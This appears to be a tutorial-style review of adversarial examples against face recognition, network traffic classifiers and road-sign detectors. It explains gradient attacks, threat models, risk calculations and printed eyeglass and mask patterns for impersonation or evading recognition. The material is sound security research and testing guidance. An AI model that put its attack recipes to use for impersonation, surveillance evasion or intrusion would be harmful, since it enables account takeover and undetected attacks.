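# Adversarial Examples in Biometric Identification and Traffic Classification: Testing for Them and Tracing the Harm

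## Biometric matchers, traffic classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (its parameters, or weights) fitted to a large set of examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The alteration is called a perturbation. It can be changed pixels in a photograph, a printed pattern that a person wears, or a few bytes of padding in a packet of network data, and a human observer would often notice nothing wrong.

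Adversarial examples matter to security because models now make decisions that some people want to subvert. Biometric identification recognises people by traits such as the face, voice or fingerprint, and is used to unlock phones, approve payments and check travellers at borders. Traffic classification sorts network connections by what they carry, so that an operator can block a service or detect an intruder. Li (2024), in *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity*, lists user authentication, intrusion detection and encrypted traffic analysis among the tasks that now rely on deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Li adds that attacks that work in theory may not do enough damage in practice to matter. How much damage they do depends heavily on the system around the model.

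### How a face matcher reaches a decision

A modern face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists, rather than comparing the photographs pixel by pixel. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) break this process into stages in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*.

In the first step, detection, a neural network finds the face in the image and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks (eyes, nose, mouth, jaw) and rotates and scales the crop until they sit in standard positions. When Google's researchers added alignment to their FaceNet system, accuracy on a common benchmark rose from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two-thirds of the errors.

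Another network converts the aligned crop into a feature vector, commonly a few hundred numbers long. Developers train this network on a huge collection of faces, adjusting its weights until pictures of one person give nearby vectors and pictures of different people give distant ones. FaceNet's training set held 200 million images of 8 million people. Last, the matcher computes how alike two vectors are, often by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), and compares the result with a threshold. With F(a) and F(b) for the vectors of two images and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

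accept if cos(F(a), F(b)) ≥ τ, otherwise reject

A matcher makes a false match when it accepts the wrong person as the enrolled one, and a false non-match when it rejects the right person. Kilany and Mahfouz call these errors false acceptance and false rejection. Raising τ makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so neither rate is very informative alone. Evaluators usually fix a false match rate and report the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts at that setting.

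In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a passport, and the system makes a single comparison. In one-to-many identification, the system compares a face with every entry in a gallery and returns the closest ones, or none. Searching a large gallery makes a false match much more likely. Suppose a comparison between two strangers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false match. A search through 10,000 strangers makes 10,000 such comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. An operator with a large gallery therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier for someone who only wants to avoid being recognised.

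Published accuracy figures are of little use here. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 web photographs released in 2007, accuracy rose from 97.35% with Facebook's DeepFace to 99.83% with a later system, ArcFace. But the standard test contains only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and nobody in the photographs was trying to pass for someone else.

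The stages also limit an attacker. A perturbation on a face has to survive cropping, rotation and rescaling before it reaches the network that computes the vector. In some systems, the attacker also has to pass a liveness check, which tests whether the trait comes from a living person present at the sensor.

### Network traffic and road traffic

Researchers use the word "traffic" for data moving across a network and for vehicles moving along a road, frequently without saying which.

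A phone and a server exchange data in packets, and the sequence of packets in one connection is called a flow. Encryption scrambles the packets' contents, but *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) points out that their lengths, directions and timing remain visible to anyone on the path, although network conditions can distort them. A large download sends big packets one way and small acknowledgements the other, while a voice call sends a steady stream of small packets both ways. A classifier uses such patterns to infer the application, the service or the user's activity without decrypting anything.

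Traffic classifiers differ in their inputs. Many use summary features of the whole flow, and *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) lists the common ones: packet and byte counts, duration, the distribution of packet lengths, the ratio between directions, bursts, and the gaps between arrivals. AppScanner, an older system for recognising apps, reduces the packet sizes to eighteen statistics and passes them to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Other designs keep the packets in order and let a neural network find the patterns. *PRIME* (2025) does this for the first packets of a flow, recording each packet's payload size, direction, time since the previous packet and TCP window size (how much data the receiver can accept). It also reads a fixed number of payload bytes, truncating longer flows and padding shorter ones with zeros.

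Simple traffic classifiers can perform as well as elaborate ones. On the dataset that best suited its neural model, *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between that model and a set of decision trees that used twenty packet sizes and trained in three seconds. This matters for risk assessment because a working classifier may depend on a few quantities that the sender controls. A sender can pad or delay packets within the limits set by the protocol and the purpose of the connection. An intrusion detection system, which labels network activity as normal or malicious, often uses similar measurements, and there the sender is an attacker.

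Road sign recognition works on images and has more in common with the face matcher. A detector scans each video frame and marks regions that seem to contain a sign. The detector, or a separate classifier that receives the cropped region, then assigns a label from a fixed list (stop, yield, speed limit 50) and a confidence score. The software drops low-confidence results and may combine several frames before it displays a speed limit or passes one to the vehicle's controls. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) judge detectors harder to fool than plain classifiers because the attacker has to disrupt the labelling of many overlapping boxes of different sizes. Even so, researchers have used stickers to change the label that software gives a real sign.

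Vehicles involve both network traffic and road traffic. A car's control units exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus. Cars also exchange radio messages with one another and with roadside equipment (V2X). A model that checks these messages for forgeries is a network classifier, but its mistakes can lead to a collision.

### Defining the adversarial example

People fooled classifiers long before the term "adversarial examples" existed. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Even earlier, Matsumoto and colleagues fooled biometric recognition systems with fake fingerprints moulded from plastic-like materials.

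In 2013, two groups independently treated evasion as a gradient-based optimisation problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files.

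Write x for an input, a list of n numbers such as pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, and f(x) for the label that the model gives it. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image.

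The smallest perturbation is not always the one an attacker wants. An input that only just crosses the model's decision boundary fails as soon as the defender nudges the threshold. Biggio and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a maximum distance from the original input and had the attack push the score as far as possible within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same idea in the form that most later work uses:

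maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in S

The correct label is y, the model's weights are θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, S is often the set of every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, which is called a bound on the maximum norm.

An attacker targets a face matcher's similarity score because the matcher has no fixed list of labels. To impersonate a victim whose enrolled photograph is v, the attacker looks for the δ in S that maximises cos(F(x + δ), F(v)), and succeeds once the value reaches τ. To avoid recognition, the attacker minimises the similarity to their own enrolled photograph, and succeeds once it falls below τ.

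Limiting every input to a small change makes less sense for packets. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker's constraints vary with the application. A constraint might allow a feature only to increase, or require some features to change together. Padding a packet, for example, increases its size along with the flow's byte count and average packet size.

### A linear example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest account of why tiny changes can matter, and it needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

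score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then assigns one label if the score is above zero and another if it is below. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the score the most by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score a little, and if the n weights have average size m, the total drop is ε × m × n.

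A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a classifier 10,000 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01 and each pixel can change by 0.01, each pixel can shift the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all of them together can shift it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 can then score −0.4 and get the other label. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, no pixel changes by more than three levels.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller. A model can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail against a deliberately chosen perturbation.

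The number of inputs matters too. For a classifier with only twenty packet sizes as inputs, the same weights and the same limit would move the score by only 0.002. This somewhat understates the change, since a model with so few inputs would normally have larger weights. Still, an attacker on such a classifier should expect to make a few large changes instead of thousands of invisible ones.

Researchers dispute whether this arithmetic explains the weakness of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so researchers can count the regions between an image and its adversarial version. The paper found many regions,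 and the attack's directions crossed more boundaries than random directions did. This is good evidence against the claim that a network is simply linear around each input. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. The attack derived from the linear argument works whichever explanation is correct.

### Two basic algorithms

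That attack is the fast gradient sign method. It applies the linear recipe to a network by asking which way each input pushes the loss at the current point:

1. Run the model on x and compute the loss against the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, supplies it cheaply.
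3. Keep only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the input: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, and check the new label.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label computes the loss against that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

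For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they set ε to 0.25. That is a noticeable change, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so a high confidence score does not show that an input is genuine.

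Projected gradient descent takes many small steps in place of one large one. The attacker starts at a random point inside the permitted set and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit, and this correction is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and goes round again:

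xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection and t is the step number. Recomputing the gradient at each step makes the method strong, because on a curved loss surface the best initial direction soon stops being the best.

Mądry and colleagues measured the difference between one-step and multi-step attacks on a network they had hardened by adversarial training, which is training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The network classified images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's accuracy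 under attack by about ten percentage points.

The 45.8% figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might push it lower. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not cover attackers who change the image in other ways, such as rotating it. All these rates also measure the model alone, because the researchers gave altered pixels straight to the network, with no camera, face detector or liveness check in between.

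The 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues already had a projection step. It also had a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples, which suits network data. Following the gradient alone can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's score is unreliable and the attack may fail. The added term requires the attacker to make more changes but makes evasion more likely. Biggio and colleagues liken this to mimicry attacks on intrusion detection, which disguise malicious packets as ordinary ones.

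### What the attacker knows

Every attack described so far is an evasion attack, which manipulates the input and leaves the trained model unchanged. A poisoning attack corrupts the training itself, for instance by adding false examples to the training data.

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but testers assume this level of knowledge to find the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the type of model. A black-box attacker knows the model only through its outputs, or not at all.

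Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a face matcher knows that it takes images of faces and that its developers trained it on such images. Without some idea of what the model measures, an attacker cannot change its output. Biggio and Roli give the example of adding code that never executes, which does not affect malware detectors that monitor a program as it runs.

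Some black-box attackers send the model many slightly different inputs and learn from its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the model's confidence scores from harder ones that use only its final label, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some systems prevent an attacker from making that many, such as a phone that locks after a few failed attempts, but an attacker with a copy of the same software on their own computer can make them there.

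An attacker can instead prepare the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. In Biggio and colleagues' version, the attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, for example by capturing network traffic. If the attacker can query the target, they use its outputs to label the data. They then train a surrogate on the labelled data, use their full knowledge of the surrogate to craft an adversarial example against it, and submit that example to the target. This method also lets an attacker target models that have no usable gradient, such as AppScanner's random forest.

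An attack that uses an example made on one model against another works only if the example transfers, meaning that it fools the second model too. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on several digit classifiers and found that between 2% and 87.1% of examples fooled a second model, depending on the pair. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to similar models learning similar weights. To check this, they gave examples made on a deep network to two simpler models, one linear and one deliberately non-linear. When both the deep network and the simpler model erred, the linear model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the non-linear model.

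The way the surrogate was trained matters as much as its design. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR10 network with seven-step examples made on two other copies of it. Examples from a copy hardened the same way cut accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while those from a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0%. So when examples made on a surrogate fail against a face matcher or a flow classifier, the cause may be a poor surrogate rather than a robust target.

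## Specifying the attacker, the error and the harm

Before building any adversarial example, a tester should write down five things: the decision the classifier makes, the error an attacker would want, what the attacker can touch and know, how many attempts they get, and what the system does with a wrong answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call for threat models that are this precise and account for the attacker's costs. Published work often falls short of this. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) often had to infer the attacker's abilities from the description of the algorithm.

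### The decision and the error

A face matcher produces a similarity score, but a bank has to decide whether to let the person holding the phone into an account. At a border, the same matcher may support two decisions. A traveller with someone else's passport wants a false match with the passport photograph (impersonation), while a traveller on a watchlist wants a false non-match with their own watchlist photograph (obfuscation). Impersonation is usually harder because it requires a match with one particular person, so the tester needs a separate success rate for each attack.

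With network traffic, the wrong label may not help the attacker. Suppose an operator blocks both video and file sharing. If padding makes the classifier label a video stream as file sharing, a researcher may count a successful attack, but the operator still blocks the stream. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) lists this kind of mismatch among the reasons supposedly real-world attacks may carry little risk. It also lists cases where academics can sometimes fool a production system but it is unclear who else would want to.

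Some attackers only want to disrupt a service. Vassilev and colleagues call this an availability breakdown, as opposed to an integrity violation, in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Examples of availability breakdowns include blocking a competitor's legitimate traffic and sending inputs that slow the model down.

The table lists the main errors and the immediate effect of each. For road signs, a hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there.

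| Error | First consequence | What may limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| False match at login | Account takeover | A second factor, a cap on payments |
| False non-match at login | Lockout of the real user | Another way to log in |
| False non-match against a watchlist | Escape from the watchlist | An officer who checks documents |
| Detector passes malicious traffic | Missed intrusion | Other detectors, access controls |
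| Classifier blocks legitimate traffic | Loss of service for real users | Staff who can lift the block |
| Vehicle misses a real sign | No stop, or the wrong speed | Map data, the driver, other sensors |
| Vehicle detects a sign that is not there | Needless braking or change of speed | Map data, the driver, other sensors |

The last column matters as much as the first. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) gives the example of a vehicle that compares the signs it reads with a map. The model is as easy to fool as it would be without the map, but the vehicle can detect the error before acting on it.

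### What the attacker can touch and know

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues divide attackers who target vehicles into outsiders and insiders. An outsider can only change the surroundings or interfere with a sensor. An insider can tamper with the training data or use malware, for instance, to replace an image on its way to the model. A similar distinction applies to biometric checks. Wearing printed glasses in front of a camera is a presentation attack, while feeding an image into the software behind the camera is a camera injection attack.

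The attacker's reach determines which perturbations a test should allow. A person who injects images can change every pixel. A person standing in front of a camera cannot, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, explain, because the background is out of reach and faint changes across a whole image are hard to print and photograph accurately. They write the physical attack as

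x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the original image, p is the printed patch, and M is 1 for the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The change under the patch can be large. A tester who alters every pixel slightly therefore learns little about the risk from printed glasses. On a network, the sender cannot pad or delay the replies unless they also run the server.

A tester should assume that the attacker has pictures of the victim. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) warn that biometric traits are not secrets, because anyone can photograph a face and people leave fingerprints on what they touch.

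Access to the model is harder to get. Most of the vehicle attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed assumed full knowledge of the model, and only four of the 21 papers attacked it as a black box. The reviewers consider full knowledge unrealistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close surrogate. They also found that almost none of the attacks needed inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle, so a manufacturer gains little by keeping the rest of the design secret.

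*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders do not have the gradients of a deployed intrusion detection model, and that operators do not set up these systems for outsiders to query. Citing earlier work, it adds that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This lack of evidence supports the argument less than it appears to, because an attacker who evades a detector leaves no alert.

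The cases that researchers have found suggest that attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 4,600 samples that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. The study identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A threat model that includes only experts with full access to the model would miss these attackers.

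### From a fooled model to harm

Consider a bank that lets customers log in with their faces, and an attacker who wears adversarial glasses to impersonate a customer. All the numbers here are invented. The attack has to get through four steps:

1. The pattern on the glasses survives the camera and the cropping, and reaches the matcher intact (probability 0.5).
2. The matcher, given that input, accepts the attacker as the customer (0.6).
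3. The liveness check fails to stop an attacker who has fooled the matcher (0.1).
4. Later checks, such as a review of logins from unfamiliar devices, also fail (0.2).

The probability that one attempt leads to an account takeover is the product:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006

A researcher who tested only the matcher would report an attack success rate of 60%, but the rate for the whole system is 0.6%.

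Each number has to be conditional on the attack having passed the earlier steps. Suppose the bank tested its liveness check with photographs held up to the camera, and the check missed 10% of them. An attacker wearing glasses is a living person, so the check may miss far more of these attacks. If it misses half, the probability per attempt rises from 0.6% to 3%.

Even the rate for the whole system is only the probability that an attempt succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. If the bank faced 1,000 such attempts a year and lost an average of $2,000 per takeover, it could expect six takeovers and a loss of $12,000. With the same matcher and only ten attempts a year, its expected loss would be $120.

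The matcher's ordinary error rate can mislead in the other direction. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured with impostors who make no effort to look like the victim, and cautions that this rate does not account for active impersonation. In this example, a bank that used the rate as the probability of a takeover would underestimate the risk by a factor of 60.

On the road, an altered object changes the camera image, the model makes a wrong prediction from that image, and the vehicle's response leads to a failure such as a collision. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that some attackers choose the wrong prediction for its effect, for example with a patch that reverses the predicted steering angle so that the car leaves its lane, while others cause any error they can and watch what the vehicle does. The second approach requires less knowledge of the vehicle,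 but it doesn't guarantee harm, and some attacks that fool a detector have no effect on the driving.

### What a limit on attempts does

Risk accumulates over repeated attempts as it does over comparisons in a search through a large gallery. If attempts on the bank are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.006, an attacker who makes 100 of them gets in with probability 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45%. Limiting the attacker to five attempts cuts this to about 3%, a factor of 15, without any change to the model.

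Real limits are often looser than that. NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system adequately detects presentation attacks. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and it must disable the biometric after 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection. An attacker could make all 100 attempts with about 45 minutes of waiting. To hold the attacker to 3%, the bank would have to allow no attempts after the fifth failure, and NIST lets agencies set lower limits. NIST also recommends disregarding earlier failures once the real user logs in, which would give fresh attempts to an attacker who lives with the victim.

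An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. NIST recommends that systems accept fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks in testing. At exactly 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. But NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a device that holds a cryptographic key, so the attacker would need that too.

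A limit on attempts per account does not stop someone who is willing to attack any account. In the bank example, five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would produce about 30 takeovers, although the attacker would need a new pair of glasses for each victim. Anyone who can fail on purpose often enough can also use the limit to lock out the real user.

Attempts take different forms in other systems. A network sender can open many connections, and Li describes attackers who change a few features at a time and infer from whether they receive an acknowledgement if the traffic got through. This works against a system that blocks traffic, but much less well against one that only alerts its staff. An altered road sign gives the attacker another attempt with every passing car, without further work.

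The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose the liveness check depends entirely on the glasses, so that one pair in ten always passes and the rest never do. The average attempt still succeeds 0.6% of the time, but an attacker with a good pair has a 6% chance on each attempt and one with a bad pair never succeeds. Over 100 attempts, the overall chance of at least one success is about 10%, rather than the 45% calculated by assuming independence. Over five attempts, it is 2.7% rather than 3.0%.

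Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who can tell which step failed can adjust the glasses, and the fifth attempt may be much better than the first. A tester can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by giving each simulated attacker all the attempts the system allows and counting how many attackers get in.

### How surveys describe the danger

Surveys commonly name identity theft and road accidents as consequences of adversarial examples, but support this mostly with experiments on models. Kilany and Mahfouz call identity theft an "apparent security risk" but cite no case of it. Wang and colleagues write more cautiously that impersonation could lead to identity theft or unauthorised access. They collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition. They cite 26 papers for laboratory tests, but only four for tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions,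 such as phone unlocking. The measure they found most often was the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies.

Li warns of severe consequences but gives misclassification itself as an example, which treats the error as the harm. The survey's evidence on intrusion detection consists largely of results such as a neural network's accuracy falling from 95.1% to 18% under one attack. The drop shows a serious weakness in the model, but we can't tell from it whether an intruder could have sent the altered traffic or done any damage with it.

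Descriptions of research demonstrations can also read like reports of real incidents. In their introduction, Vassilev and colleagues mention "well-known cases" in which vehicles swerved into oncoming lanes and systems misidentified people wearing glasses in high-security settings. One of their references is an experiment with printed eyeglass frames, which they later describe as a research attack. Elsewhere they make the difference explicit, for example by noting that researchers evaded a detector of malware's command traffic and that this did not lead to attacks in the wild. They also report real fraud against face checks, though the perpetrators used masks, wigs and deepfakes.

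*A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) lists fraud, identity theft and accidents as possible consequences. One of its examples is a 2023 incident in which a Waymo vehicle hit a towed pickup truck angled across a traffic lane. The review attributes the collision to the car's perception system. A badly towed truck is not an adversarial example, so the incident is evidence that perception errors can cause collisions, but not that attackers have caused any.

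*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) calls adversarial examples a "huge threat" to sign recognition and five other driving tasks, citing one reference for each task. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), by contrast, found few scenarios in which a model's lack of robustness had strong security consequences, and noted that publications nonetheless used robustness as a stand-in for security and safety.

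Tests on whole vehicles are better evidence, but there are few of them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 search results from 2017 to 2024 and kept 21 papers. The number fell partly because they were strict about publication venues, so the drop does not measure how rare such tests are. They also excluded papers whose claimed real-world evaluation involved only photographing signs with a camera mounted on a car, without an automated vehicle. Most of the attacks in the papers they kept took place in simulators, and only one paper reported crashes involving pedestrians.

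## Testing face recognition

An impersonator has to raise their similarity score against the victim's enrolled photograph to the matcher's threshold, while someone avoiding recognition has to push the score against their own enrolled photograph below it. An attacker who feeds an image file straight to the matcher can stop as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Crossing it once is not enough in front of a camera, because the score changes from one frame to the next.

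### How far the score has to move

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.40, and the attacker's face normally scores 0.10 against the victim's photograph and 0.70 against the attacker's own (these numbers are invented). A perturbation that raises the first score to an average of 0.40 fails in half the frames. If lighting and pose make the scores vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, an impersonator who wants to pass in 95% of frames must raise the first score to an average of 0.40 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.48. Someone who wants to go unrecognised in 95% of frames must lower the second score to an average of about 0.32.

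Both attackers have to shift the score by 0.38, but impersonation is harder. In 512 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. Almost any large change to the attacker's vector therefore lowers its similarity to their own photograph, but very few changes bring it close to the victim's vector.

The result also depends on where the operator sets τ. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, measured the thresholds of four open-source face models on a large set of web photographs. Depending on the model, the threshold was 0.18 to 0.23 for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.23 to 0.29 for 1 in 10,000, and 0.29 to 0.34 for 1 in 100,000, so 0.40 would be a strict setting for these models.

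With the same spread, an impersonation attack with an average similarity score of 0.30 passes in about 2% of frames at a threshold of 0.40 and in about 92% at 0.23. Lowering the threshold makes obfuscation harder. An obfuscation attack with an average score of 0.32 escapes recognition in about 95% of frames at 0.40 but in only 4% at 0.23. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the false match rate at the threshold used.

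An attack's success also depends on how many frames the software checks. Suppose it checks ten independent frames and accepts a person as soon as one matches. An impersonator who passes in half of all frames will then get through almost every time, while someone who evades recognition in 95% of frames will stay unrecognised through all ten only 60% of the time. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the real effect of extra frames is smaller, but a tester should still measure success per attempt rather than per frame.

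### From pixels to something a person can wear

Most of the methods for physical attacks go back to 2016, when Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. They began with digital attacks that could change any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so changes that small would have been lost in printing.

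They therefore confined the perturbation to a pair of glasses, where the colour changes could be large without looking out of place. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Two penalties kept the pattern printable. The first, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, since cameras blur abrupt changes:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

The second penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. For each pixel in the pattern, they multiplied its distances from all 30 colours. The product is zero if the pixel matches any of them and grows as the pixel moves away from all of them.

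A pattern also has to work from more than one angle. Sharif and colleagues optimised it over a whole set of photographs of the wearer, and at each step they shifted the glasses by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. Athalye and colleagues later generalised this idea as expectation over transformation, which Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe as the standard way to make physical attacks. Write A(x, p) for a photograph x of the attacker with the pattern p applied to it. The attacker simulates K random views t₁ to t_K, each with its own scale, rotation and lighting, and optimises the average score over all of them:

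maximise (1/K) Σ cos(F(tₖ(A(x, p))), F(v))

For obfuscation, the attacker minimises the average similarity to e instead.

Suppose one pattern scores 0.60 from the front but 0.20 from the left and the right, while another scores 0.45 from all three. The averages are 0.33 and 0.45, so the method selects the second pattern, which passes a threshold of 0.40 in every view. But a pattern that scored 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30 would have a higher average, 0.50, and pass in only one view. A tester should therefore report how often the attack crosses the threshold as well as the mean similarity.

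The simulated views also have to resemble what the camera produces. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) write in *Face De-Identification* that perturbations made without a model of the camera's image processing lose much of their effect after realistic capture. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that the method suits flat, rigid stickers better than a face, which is curved and moves.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

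Sharif and colleagues tested their printed glasses frames, which cost about $0.22 a pair, on three members of their own team. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The team attacked two networks whose internals they knew completely. One could recognise ten people and the other 143, including the three wearers in both cases.

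| Network | Wearer | Obfuscation | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Second | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Third | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Success varied far more between pairs of wearer and target than within a pair. Each wearer tried to impersonate a randomly chosen target on each network, and some seem to have had targets they could not impersonate. The third wearer could not evade the ten-person network with the standard frames and needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with him because he was the only person in its training set who wore them.

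These networks chose the most likely name from a fixed list, unlike the matchers that banks and phones use. Without a threshold, they had to name somebody even when no name fitted well. The last column gives the results when Sharif and colleagues required a minimum probability of 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one. Two of the six impersonations then failed completely. The other four still worked at least 48% of the time, which is strong evidence that glasses can fool a known model in a controlled room. The experiment provides much less evidence about models that the attacker cannot inspect.

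### Hats, masks and make-up

Later work changed what the attacker wears and how much of the face it covers. In the follow-up *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a network to design the glasses. Wei and colleagues explain that the network learned from pictures of real eyewear because nobody could write a formula for "inconspicuous". Other researchers put stickers on hats, which gave them a larger area to work with.

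During the Covid-19 pandemic, a cloth mask became an obvious way to wear an adversarial pattern. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such mask, with the same pattern for every wearer, lowered the ArcFace model's average similarity score by 0.554. In the example above, a drop that large would take the attacker's own score from 0.70 to about 0.15, far below any plausible threshold.

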